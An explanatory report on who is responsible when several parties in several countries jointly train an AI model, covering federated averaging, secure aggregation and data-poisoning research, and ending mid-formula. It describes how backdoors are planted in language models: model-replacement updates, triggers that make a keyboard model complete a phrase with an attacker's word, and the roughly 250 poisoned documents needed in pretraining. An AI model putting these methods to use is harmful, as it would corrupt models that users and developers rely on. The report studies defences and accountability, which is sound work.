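# Responsibility for AI models trained by several parties in several countries

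## How training is divided among parties, and what responsibility means

Most AI models come from a single organisation, which gathers the data, runs the computers and releases the result. Others come from several parties who train one model together, either because no party has everything the training needs or because they are not allowed to share what they have. Hospitals do this with patient records they cannot legally pool, phone companies with messages that stay on users' phones, and groups of volunteers with computers they lend over the internet. The best-known technique is federated learning, in which each party keeps its data and sends back only changes to the model. Researchers at Google named it in 2016.

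Suppose that three hospitals, in Spain, Germany and Canada, use federated learning to train a model that detects strokes on brain scans. A university organises the project and combines the hospitals' contributions on servers rented from a cloud company. A software firm in the United States designed the model and sells it. A year later, a fourth hospital discovers that the model reports nearly every scan with a certain small mark in the corner as healthy, and by then a patient has gone untreated. Somebody may have planted this behaviour, or one of the three hospitals may have supplied a batch of scans with wrong labels. Each of those hospitals can search only its own scans. The university kept only combined totals, and the cloud company has logs of machine use. The firm has the finished model and can reproduce the fault, but that doesn't show where it came from.

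### The four roles

The hospitals in this story are data holders (called "clients" in the technical literature), which are people or organisations whose data goes into the training. The university is both the aggregator, which combines the contributions into the shared model, and the coordinator, which organises the project and sets its rules. The cloud company is a compute provider. The software firm is the model developer, which designs and releases the model.

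One body often holds more than one role. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on joint projects between organisations. In every deployment they learned of, a single trusted body signed up the members, handled the contracts, combined the models and monitored the system. This was usually the data holder leading the consortium. Trust in such a body can be misplaced. *AuditFL* (2026), a proposal for recording each training round on a public ledger, treats the coordinator as a possible wrongdoer because it could leave out participants' updates or score them by a weak rule.

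Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, list what a dishonest person in each position could inspect or tamper with. Rearranged by role, and with the compute provider added, the positions look like this:

| Party | Can see | Usually cannot see | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data holder | Its own data; the shared model in each round it joins | Other holders' data and updates | Which records it trains on; the update it sends |
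| Aggregator or coordinator | Every update in every round, or only their sum under secure aggregation | The training data | Who joins; the rule for combining updates; when training stops |
| Compute provider | Files and traffic on its own machines, unless encryption or sealed hardware hides them | Work on other providers' machines | Whether its machines run, and whether they run the agreed program |
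| Model developer | The finished model and its test results, often earlier versions too | The data holders' records | Design, testing, release and documentation |

A developer who trained alone would have all the data and all the intermediate results on its own disks. Here nobody does.

The division of labour can also change. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) redefined federated learning by its privacy principles instead of by where the computing happens, and *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a system at Google that uses trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor designed to keep out even the machine's owner. Such hardware can also give outsiders evidence of which program it ran, so an aggregator could prove that it had followed the rules, provided the hardware is secure. Avent and colleagues considered making it reliably secure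 an open problem.

### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard procedure, federated averaging.

1. The aggregator picks the data holders who will take part.
2. It sends each of them the current model, a long list of numbers written $w_t$.
3. Data holder $k$ trains this copy on its own $n_k$ examples, usually in several passes, shifting the numbers each time in the direction that reduces the error. It ends with its own version, $w_{t+1}^{k}$.
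4. It sends back that version, or else the difference from $w_t$. The difference is its update.
5. The aggregator averages the versions, weighting each by its share of the examples, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

With $K$ data holders and $n$ examples in all, the last step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Real models have millions or billions of numbers, but to show the arithmetic, suppose the stroke model has only one, which starts at 2.0. Hospital A trains its copy to 2.5 on 100 scans, hospital B to 2.2 on 300, and hospital C to 2.05 on 600. Weighting each result by the hospital's share of the 1,000 scans gives a new shared model of 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 2.05 = 2.14.

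A could abuse this. If it wants the shared model at 3.0, it can ignore its scans and report 11.1 instead of 2.5, though an aggregator that looks at the individual reports would probably notice. A could also report 2.5 truthfully but claim 900 scans instead of 100, which moves the average to 2.30. An aggregator that never sees the scans cannot check that number.

Averaging works, which is a little surprising because two neural networks can do the same task with quite different numbers. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-reading networks, each network on a different set of 600 examples. The average was bad when the two networks started from different random numbers, but when they started from the same numbers, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why everyone begins the round from the same model in the second step.

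### Secure aggregation

An update can reveal a good deal about the data it was computed from. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts the next word on a phone. Such a model commonly has at least one number for each word in its vocabulary, and that number changes only if the user typed the word, so anyone who reads the update can list the user's recent words. The aggregator needs only the total of all the updates to compute the average, and secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that shows it only that total.

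In the three-hospital example, each hospital multiplies its change by its number of scans, which gives 100 × 0.5 = 50 for A, 300 × 0.2 = 60 for B, and 600 × 0.05 = 30 for C. The total is 140, and dividing it by the 1,000 scans gives the change of 0.14 found above. Before sending anything, each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. The arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, like a clock, so 1,140 becomes 140 and −768 becomes 232. The scan counts can go through the same procedure.

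| Hospital | True value | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | +417 (with B), +268 (with C) | 735 |
| B | 60 | −417 (with A), +530 (with C) | 173 |
| C | 30 | −268 (with A), −530 (with B) | 232 |

The aggregator adds 735, 173 and 232 to get 1,140, and keeps the last three digits, 140. The masks cancel because each was added once and subtracted once. On its own, each of the three numbers the aggregator received is as good as random.

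If C's connection fails before it sends its number, A's and B's numbers add up to 908 instead of 110, because the total still includes 798 from the two masks that C would have cancelled. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each participant split its masks into coded pieces and give them to the others beforehand, so that enough of the others together can rebuild the masks if that participant drops out. But a curious aggregator could then falsely report that C had dropped out, collect the pieces and unmask a number that C had in fact sent. To prevent this, each participant adds a second, private mask to its number. For any one participant, the others will release pieces of either the shared masks or the private mask, but never both. The finished protocol works even if up to a third of the participants fail to complete it.

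These measures protect the participants from the aggregator, but they don't protect the model from a participant that submits bad updates. Bonawitz and colleagues assume that the users follow the protocol honestly and that only the server may cheat. From a strange total, the university could tell that something was wrong, but not at which hospital. Avent and colleagues suggest research into a partial remedy, zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a participant show that its update meets agreed conditions without revealing the update. Privacy is also weaker in a small group. Any two of the three hospitals can combine their figures and subtract them from the total to learn the third's.

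### Phones, institutions and borrowed computers

Cross-device federated learning runs on large numbers of small devices, such as phones. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices in a round and between 100,000 and 10 million over the whole training. The aggregator does not address devices individually, most take part only once, and at least 5% of those in a round typically drop out. Cross-silo learning, which the stroke project uses, typically joins between 2 and 100 identified institutions, most of which take part in every round. One bad participant could do enormous damage among three hospitals but may have no effect among millions of phones. However, the hospitals have signed contracts and can locate each other if something goes wrong.

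Whereas federated learning splits up the data, another kind of joint training splits up the computers. People use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably for this kind, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes them by who is in charge. In distributed training, one organisation runs the job across several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. This adds little to the problem of responsibility, since one company still directs the whole run. In decentralised training, many independent parties supply the computers over the internet. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which the startup Prime Intellect trained on machines on different continents. Both kinds benefit from newer methods that cut the communication between machines, often by a factor of as much as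 500. INTELLECT-1's machines, for example, synchronised once every 38 minutes.

Kryś and colleagues strictly define decentralised training as having no central coordinator, and they acknowledge that no training protocol had fully met this definition by 2025. Either the copies of the model synchronised through one server, or some organisation assigned the work and monitored the machines. This remaining centre matters for responsibility because a regulator or an injured person can still go to it. Without it, they warn, there might be "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". Avent and colleagues had noted earlier that even a network without a server needs someone to choose the model and the algorithm, and to debug failures. The participants could settle such matters by a vote, but that would not give an injured person a clear party to sue.

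### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means corrupting a model during its training. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes two routes. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples, for instance by relabelling stroke scans as healthy. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's numbers themselves, which in federated learning means sending in a false update, such as 11.1 in place of 2.5. The two can look alike to the aggregator, because bad data also reaches it as a bad update. The difference matters for blame because model poisoning requires control of what a participant sends, whereas anyone who can reach the scans, such as a technician or an equipment supplier, can poison data. A hospital that then trains on the poisoned data in good faith is as much a victim as a culprit.

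Some attackers only want the model to perform badly, and ordinary testing may reveal the poor performance. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour planted by poisoning, is harder to find because it appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Avent and colleagues describe an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The model learns to connect the mark with birds and still classifies everything else correctly. The trigger can also be an ordinary feature of the scene, so that the model classifies every green car as a bird without any mark. Known defences require a close look at the training data, a clean set of similar data, or full control over training, and an aggregator in federated learning may have none of these. How much attackers can achieve against deployed systems is disputed.

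A bad update also does not show whether anyone meant harm. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that, for purposes of detection, deliberate corruption meant to lower a model's general accuracy is no different from an arbitrary system failure. The Spanish data protection authority AEPD (2025) adds in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* that when data stays at its source, nobody can compare one source with another or check the quality of the data as a whole.

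### Four senses of responsibility

To ask who was responsible for the untreated patient is to ask at least four things.

One question about responsibility is who could have prevented the failure. That depends on what each party was technically able to see and change at the time, and the table of roles gives a first answer. Hospital A could have checked its labels. The university could have examined the updates if it had not masked them. The firm could have tested more widely, though it would have needed luck to test for that particular mark.

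Another question is who had a regulatory duty, meaning an obligation that a public authority enforces, often with the power to punish a breach even if nobody is harmed. Examples are keeping patient data secure and documenting a model. Dividing the work among several parties does not remove these duties. AEPD states that the decentralised nature of federated learning exempts nobody from data protection law. But the law assigns duties to its own categories, such as the "provider" in the EU AI Act (roughly, whoever puts a model on the market under its own name), and these categories may not match the engineers' roles.

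The patient will care most about civil liability, the obligation to compensate someone for a loss. A claimant generally has to connect the loss to something the defendant did or supplied, which could be slow and expensive with six organisations in at least four countries. Some legal systems help by imposing joint and several liability, which lets the injured person claim the whole loss from any one liable party. The liable parties then divide the cost among themselves.

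Finally, the parties make promises to one another. All the projects that Kuo and colleagues heard about ran under contracts, which covered matters such as the training protocol, what each member expected of the data, who could use the model, and penalties for breach. A contract gives the parties enough confidence to begin and a means of retaliation after an attack, though it does not prevent one. The patient is not a party to the contract and will usually have to seek a remedy another way.

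These senses of responsibility can conflict, most clearly in secure aggregation. A university that masks the updates fulfills its duty to protect patient data but loses its ability to trace a bad update. Masking also weakens the contract, because a penalty for poisoning has little effect if nobody can show who did it. Some consortia avoid the conflict by not masking updates. One platform operator told Kuo and colleagues that it was not really using privacy-enhancing technologies, since its collaborations did not require them. Its aggregator may then be able to read every update, which helps identify culprits but requires a lot of trust from the data holders. The mathematics of masking cannot settle the harder question of whether a party that chose not to look at the updates should answer for what it would have seen.

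## Phone keyboards: poisoning when millions of devices train one model

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, learns from what people type while the text stays on their phones. Google aggregates the updates from these phones, but it chose to build the system so that its own engineers cannot access any single phone's update. Gboard was one of the earliest products to use federated learning, and much of the debate about poisoning has been about systems like it.

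### What Gboard trains, and on whose phones

The keyboard suggests the next word, finishes phrases and ranks the possible readings of a half-typed word. The language models behind these features are small, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters depending on the vocabulary, according to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Google trains separate models for different languages and countries, each on its own group of phones. It estimates the group at 0.8 million phones for Portuguese in Portugal and up to 16.6 million for Portuguese in Brazil. A phone may join the training when it is charging and on an unmetered connection. Each round needs at least 6,500 phones, and a model goes through several hundred to a few thousand rounds. Engineers then compare the new model with the old one in live tests.

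Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that by July 2025, every Gboard language model in production that learned from user data did so through federated learning with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can depend on any one user.

Google is the aggregator, coordinator and model developer. The phone's owner is the data holder and also provides the computing power, but controls little beyond a setting that turns the training off.

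If a phone sends a poisoned update, Google has almost no way to identify that phone afterwards. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) explains that each phone presents an attestation token, which is evidence that it runs genuine software and helps to keep out botnets (networks of hijacked devices). The token contains no device identifier. The server discards it before aggregation, along with the phone's network address, and keeps no log of individual updates. In June 2023 Google released its first keyboard language model trained with both differential privacy and secure aggregation. Engineers can open the shared model as it stood after each round, so they might work out when a backdoor appeared, but thousands of anonymous phones would have taken part in that round.

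Even identifying the phone's owner would not help much. Malware is more likely than the owner to have caused the poisoning, and owners cannot inspect the updates their phones send. It would also be very hard to prove that one phone out of 6,500 caused any particular harm. Realistically, only Google and whoever wrote the malware could be held responsible.

### One oversized update

Suppose a model has only one number, and five equally weighted phones send changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 900, the last from a hijacked phone. The average of the four honest changes is 0.325, but the average of all five is 180.26. Adding more phones does not solve this, because the attacker can send a bigger number. To move the average of 6,500 phones by a given amount, the attacker can send a change about 6,500 times that amount.

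The simplest remedy is to cap the size of every update. With a cap of 0.5, the 0.7 and the 900 both become 0.5, and the average is 0.32. A real update contains millions of numbers, so its size means its length, the square root of the sum of their squares. If an update $\Delta$ is longer than the cap $C$, the procedure shrinks all its numbers in the same proportion:

$$\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}\right)$$

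With a cap of 5, for example, the update (30, 40), which has length 50, becomes (3, 4). Xu and colleagues chose a cap of 5 for the British English next-word model. In a round of 6,500 phones, one phone can then shift the average by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008. A hundred hijacked phones can shift it a hundred times as far, so an attacker now needs many phones to do what one could do without the cap.

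Two other features of Gboard's training help limit poisoning. Every phone has equal weight, so nobody gains by lying about how many examples they hold. A timer also makes each phone wait before rejoining. In the British English training, the wait was 72 hours, and no phone took part more than four times in 980 rounds.

Google adopted the cap for differential privacy, which guarantees that the finished model would be nearly the same if any one user had not taken part. This also limits the influence of any one attacker. To provide the guarantee, the training caps each update and then adds random noise to the total. In the British English case, the noise had a standard deviation of 7 × 5 = 35 on each of the model's numbers, or about 0.005 after division by 6,500. This is several times the largest shift that a single capped phone can cause.

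However, Xu and colleagues state their guarantee for "well-behaved clients", and in their algorithm the phone itself applies the cap. The phone also runs the timer, so malware that controlled the training software might ignore both. A server that can read individual updates could cap them again, but under secure aggregation it can read only the total. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) point to range proofs, which are zero-knowledge proofs that a hidden update respects the cap, but making them efficient enough was still a research problem. Until that is solved, protection depends heavily on the attestation token.

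### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Researchers have proposed many robust aggregation rules to replace the plain average. One is the median, which takes the middle value separately for each number in the model. An attacker's value, however extreme, shifts the median no more than any other value on the same side would.

The trimmed mean discards a few of the highest and lowest values for each number and averages the rest. The aggregator has to decide how many to discard, which amounts to guessing the number of attackers.

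Krum compares whole updates by measuring the distance between every pair. It keeps the one update closest to its nearest neighbours, on the assumption that honest updates cluster together. A variant, Multi-Krum, picks several updates this way and averages them.

The table shows the result of applying each rule to the five changes above. Here the trimmed mean discards one value at each end, and Krum allows for one attacker. The table also lists the accuracy Shejwalkar and colleagues report for each rule on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, which they divided unevenly among 1,000 simulated clients.

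| Rule | Result for 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 900 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Server's work for $n$ updates grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 180.26 | 86.6% | $n$ |
| Cap of 0.5, then average | 0.32 | 86.6% | $n$ |
| Median | 0.3 | 84.2% | $n \log n$ |
| Trimmed mean | 0.4 | 86.6% | $n \log n$ |
| Krum | 0.2 | 46.9% | $n^2$ |

Krum does badly because it keeps only one update, and no single client's data resembled the whole. Multi-Krum recovers to 86.2%, but a round of 6,500 phones would require about 21 million comparisons, each between lists of millions of numbers. All three alternatives also need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. They can also mistake an unusual user for an attacker. Someone who types in a regional dialect, for example, sends unusual updates that the keyboard's model should learn from.

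### How many phones does a backdoor need?

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) argued early on, in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, that having many participants offers little protection. In their attack, called model replacement, the attacker prepares a substitute model that does its normal job well but contains a backdoor, then enlarges the update so that the substitute survives averaging. They tested the attack on an image classifier and on a word predictor, similar to Gboard's, trained on Reddit posts. The word predictor's backdoor made it complete an ordinary phrase with a word the attacker chose, so users would trigger it just by typing that phrase.

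A single attacker, selected for a single round, brought the backdoor to 100% accuracy, so the model gave the attacker's answer every time the trigger appeared. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, hijacking 8 of them was enough for 50% backdoor accuracy. An attacker who could only poison the training data needed 400 participants to achieve the same result. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that secure aggregation makes the attack easier. They found that participant-level differential privacy helped somewhat but made the model less accurate.

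They counted an attack as successful if the backdoor worked well after even one round. That standard makes sense for a security hole, but a keyboard company releases a model only after hundreds of rounds and a test, by which time the backdoor may have faded.

The next year, Sun and colleagues, three Google employees and a Google intern, published a reply. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, and their attacker tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. Honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s, so their updates counteracted the attack. The backdoor weakened as the share of hijacked participants fell below 1%. Most honest updates had a length under 2, and capping the length at 3 stopped an attacker who took part in every round and knew the cap, with almost no loss of performance on the main task. A cap of 5 did not stop the attack, though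 adding a little noise as well helped.

These results depend heavily on the task. The 2020 paper *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* reports that capping cut a backdoor's accuracy from 90% to 26% on pictures. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time after capping, and noise lowered this only a little further. People's typing is more like Reddit comments than like pictures, so the encouraging results on digits probably overstate how well these defenses would protect a keyboard.

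### Realistic numbers of attackers

In 2021 Shejwalkar and colleagues studied how many devices an attacker could realistically control in an untargeted attack, which aims only to make the model worse. Earlier papers on such attacks had assumed that the attacker could control up to 25% of the participants. For Gboard, which has roughly a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered the practical limit to be 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for poisoned updates, which require the attacker to break into the phone's software.

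Even the plain average was fairly robust at these rates. The main test used FEMNIST, a handwriting task, with 34,000 simulated clients. The paper's introduction gives a fall in accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of clients poison their data, and to 73.4% when 0.01% poison their updates. The results section instead gives a loss of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for update poisoning, so the paper is inconsistent about which attack is worse. Its results for the defences are consistent, with a loss of at most about 1 point under capping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Limiting how much data each client may contribute also worked well against data poisoning.

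The plain average's resilience has been attributed to the server selecting so few clients that most rounds contain no attacker. The FEMNIST simulation drew 50 clients a round, so with 0.01% of clients hijacked, one was selected about once in 200 rounds. At the same rate, a Gboard round of 6,500 phones would include at least one hijacked phone nearly half the time. Random selection therefore protects Gboard much less, and it has to rely mostly on the cap.

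Google trains by language and country, so controlling 0.01% of the phones means controlling only 83 in the Portuguese group, compared with 100,000 out of a billion. At the paper's price of about $25 for a cheap phone, 83 phones would cost roughly $2,000. An attacker would still have to break into the phones, get past attestation and keep up with Google's changes to the software, which Shejwalkar and colleagues rightly count as serious expenses. They add that anyone with such skills could make more money from bank fraud. That is a good argument about criminals, but it applies less well to a government that wants to influence what people type.

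The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% come from surveys and expert discussions, including at a Google workshop. Nobody has published a count of hijacked phones in a real training round. A percentage may also be the wrong measure, because in experiments a fixed number of documents poisoned language models of very different sizes.

Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which has an interest in concluding that simple defences suffice. This does not make the experiments wrong, and academics who publish attacks have an interest in alarming results. But the data from real deployments are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests on a deployed system.

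The larger problem is that we can learn little about backdoors from untargeted attacks. A keyboard model that finishes one common phrase with an advertiser's name has almost the same overall accuracy as a clean one. According to the paper's own appendix, simply relabelling data can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, although the same technique fails to damage the whole model.

### Backdoors under practical conditions

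Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-examined backdoor attacks in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They built a test framework, TFLlib, and ran six known attacks on six datasets of images, text and tables. In the practical setting, the server picked 10 of 100 clients at random each round, between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious, and clients differed in their data, computing power and connections. Attackers could not enlarge their updates, and the aggregator used a plain average with no defence. The researchers averaged attack success over the last tenth of the rounds, rather than recording it only at the end of training, and measured how much it fluctuated.

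Several attacks succeeded almost everywhere under the idealised conditions common in earlier work, but the results were uneven under practical conditions. On Texas100, a set of tabular records, an attack built on rare, untypical inputs kept working while three others mostly failed. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, one attack did very well when a particular share of clients was malicious, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, which any operator would notice. Adding attackers did not reliably make attacks more successful. However, several backdoors still worked well on pictures and text, so the risk to something like a keyboard remains.

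Chen and colleagues show how much earlier studies had assumed by calculating how many of 100 clients an attacker would need to control to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round of ten. Their answer is 71, which treats the ten selections as independent. If the server never picks the same client twice in a round, 69 are enough. The calculation is an objection to studies that simply place several attackers in every round, but a weaker objection to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, whose attack needed one participant in one round. A single hijacked client among 100 has a 10% chance of being selected in each round, and a more than 99% chance of being selected at least once in 50 rounds.

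The experiment is also much smaller than Gboard, with only 100 clients. Its malicious share of 1% to 10% is at least a hundred times what Shejwalkar and colleagues thought practical for update poisoning, and it leaves out the cap and the noise that Gboard uses. It supports the view that backdoors are real but harder to sustain than the early papers suggested, though it doesn't show how likely one is in a keyboard.

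Later and parallel work has not closed the gap. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers usually test each defence alone against a few attacks, and they offer a common benchmark, FLPoison, with 15 attacks and 17 defences. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) designed an untargeted attack in which hijacked devices never communicate with each other, as if ordinary malware had infected each one separately. It got past eight defences, and they conclude that federated learning is much less secure than people believed. By default, though, they assume that 20% of participants are malicious, which would be 200,000 phones in a system of a million. The defence that held up best used a small set of trusted data on the server as a reference. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (June 2026) examines backdoor attacks on federated learning with differential privacy, the combination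 that Gboard relies on.

### What the aggregator owes

Companies seldom build such a system from scratch, and the available software gives them little help against poisoning. Chen and colleagues list nine industrial platforms and find no poisoning defence in those of Google, Microsoft, WeBank, Huawei, ByteDance, Baidu and OpenMined. The other two, from IBM and Alibaba, include Krum or something similar. The gap is somewhat smaller than this count suggests. Google's entry is TensorFlow Federated, which the table classes as a simulator, and Sun and colleagues had already built their capping defence in it. Five of the seven also offer differential privacy, which normally involves a cap. Still, a company that installs one of these platforms and keeps the default settings may well end up with a plain average.

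This bears on the aggregator's duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. How courts would apply this duty to an aggregator is debatable, but the technical evidence suggests part of the answer. The harm is foreseeable because researchers have warned publicly about these attacks since 2018, and the aggregator, unlike phone owners, can do something about it. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, capping did not reduce accuracy and added hardly any computing, so an aggregator that didn't use a cap or an equivalent would have trouble explaining why. It could reply that most of the industry does the same, but common practice is usually only evidence of reasonable care, and a court may find that a whole industry has been careless.

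The evidence does not support a duty to install the most elaborate defence. Krum would ruin many models, and Chen and colleagues advise operators against adopting heavy defences merely because the literature favours them. They recommend testing with the operator's own mix of users and watching for accuracy that fluctuates or drops without explanation. For a keyboard, it would also be reasonable to check before release how the model completes phrases that an advertiser or political campaign might target, and to keep earlier versions in case Google has to withdraw the new one. These precautions take little effort, given how many people would see a bad suggestion.

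An aggregator that makes itself unable to trace a bad update has more reason to take precautions against one, because it can do little to repair the damage later. It may also be losing its best excuse for not checking updates, which is that checking would compromise users' privacy. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) reports that Google already uses secure hardware for some of Gboard's server-side processing. Such a server could in principle enforce the cap on every phone's update, or compare the updates with one another, without any employee seeing them.

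## The 250-document experiment: how little bad data a contributor needs

In a keyboard project, each phone has little influence on the model, and a cap can keep that influence small. Developers of large language models, however, usually pool text from many sources and train on it directly, so only filtering can keep a contributor's documents out of the training data.

Outsiders can get material into such pools cheaply. In 2023 Carlini and others examined image datasets that circulate as lists of web addresses, with the pictures left on the original websites. Some of the domain names had expired, and anyone who bought one could choose what the next user of the list would download from it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of about $60 to poison 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets of this kind.

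An experiment published in October 2025 contradicted the common assumption among researchers that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would take more work to poison because they train on more text.

### 72 models and a harmless backdoor

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the work of researchers mainly at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models received far more clean text.

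| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. This made 24 combinations, and they trained three models for each, 72 in all.

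The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever a short trigger appeared in the prompt. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Anthropic says the team chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that inserts insecure code, for example, shows up reliably only after further training. The team gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the model's output, which measures how unpredictable text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded.

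With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor worked after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

The figure of 250 is approximate. The team tested only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and 100 was too few, so the true minimum could lie anywhere between 100 and 250. With 250 documents, the 600-million-parameter model also reacted later and more weakly than the others. In a side experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, changing the learning rate, which governs how strongly each example alters the model, moved the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. There was stronger support for the general pattern that this number depends little on the amount of clean data. When the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that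 contained a trigger, using a hundred times more clean data hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack required.

Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether such backdoors survive realistic safety training and explored only a narrow range of behaviours. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that a backdoor that produces gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

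### Twenty data holders and a trillion tokens

Suppose a developer pools a trillion-token corpus from twenty data holders, each of which supplies 50 billion tokens. The poisoned documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00084% of one holder's share. If the holder's other documents are about as long, its share contains 29.8 million documents, of which one in 119,000 is poisoned.

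The chance that a random sample of $s$ documents includes at least one of the 250 is approximately

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{250}{29{,}800{,}000}\right)^{s}$$

The table compares this with the older assumption that the attacker needs 0.1% of the corpus. That would be a billion tokens, or 2% of this holder's share.

| Documents read | Chance of including one, if 250 are poisoned | Chance if 2% are poisoned |
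|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 8% | Almost 100% |
| 100,000 | 57% | Almost 100% |
| 355,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |

Reading the documents in the last row at one minute each would take about three years of full-time work. The reader would also have to recognise the poison, which is easy with gibberish but much harder with a plausible page that contains one false instruction. The example assumes that the pattern holds at a trillion tokens, nearly four times the size of the largest corpus tested.

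Software can scan every document, but it will also flag clean ones. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for multimodal training data, caught 98.4% of the poison on average and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean examples. A text filter that did equally well would flag 246 of the 250 poisoned documents and 1.6 million clean ones. That is too many to review by hand, but the holder could delete everything flagged and lose about a twentieth of its text.

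Finding a text filter that good is the harder part. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that flags unnatural wording in fine-tuning data. When allowed to flag up to 5% of clean examples, the filter caught only 2.8% of the poisoned ones in one task, because the poisoned text read more smoothly than the clean text. Ordinary data cleaning may do no better. Zhang and colleagues examined the output of a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to AI companies' web crawlers. About two thirds of the code files they checked by hand had defects, yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public cleaning pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code.

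### Why a fixed number changes who is responsible

Because poisoning takes a fixed number of documents rather than a percentage of the corpus, a data holder that supplies a thousandth of the text can plant the same backdoor as one that supplies half. A project therefore can't reasonably reserve its strictest checks for its largest contributors, and a small contributor can't defend itself by arguing that its share was too small to matter.

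The 250 documents could also come from several holders. If an attacker had placed them on websites that all twenty holders copied, each holder might have passed on 12 or 13, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the experiment. No single holder's contribution would have been enough to create the backdoor, and it would probably have appeared even if any one holder had removed its part. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and every holder could answer that it would have.

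Joint projects also remove an obstacle that protects other developers, because a data holder's text goes straight into the training corpus. Anthropic argues that its result helps attackers only a little, since their main difficulty has always been getting documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that text planted through public comments on a randomly chosen web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in.

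### Why data poisoning looked weak in federated learning

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning did little damage to federated models at realistic rates, which seems to contradict the 250-document result. However, their attackers were trying to lower a model's overall accuracy. That kind of damage does seem to depend on the proportion of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares of the pretraining text for small language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed

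$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

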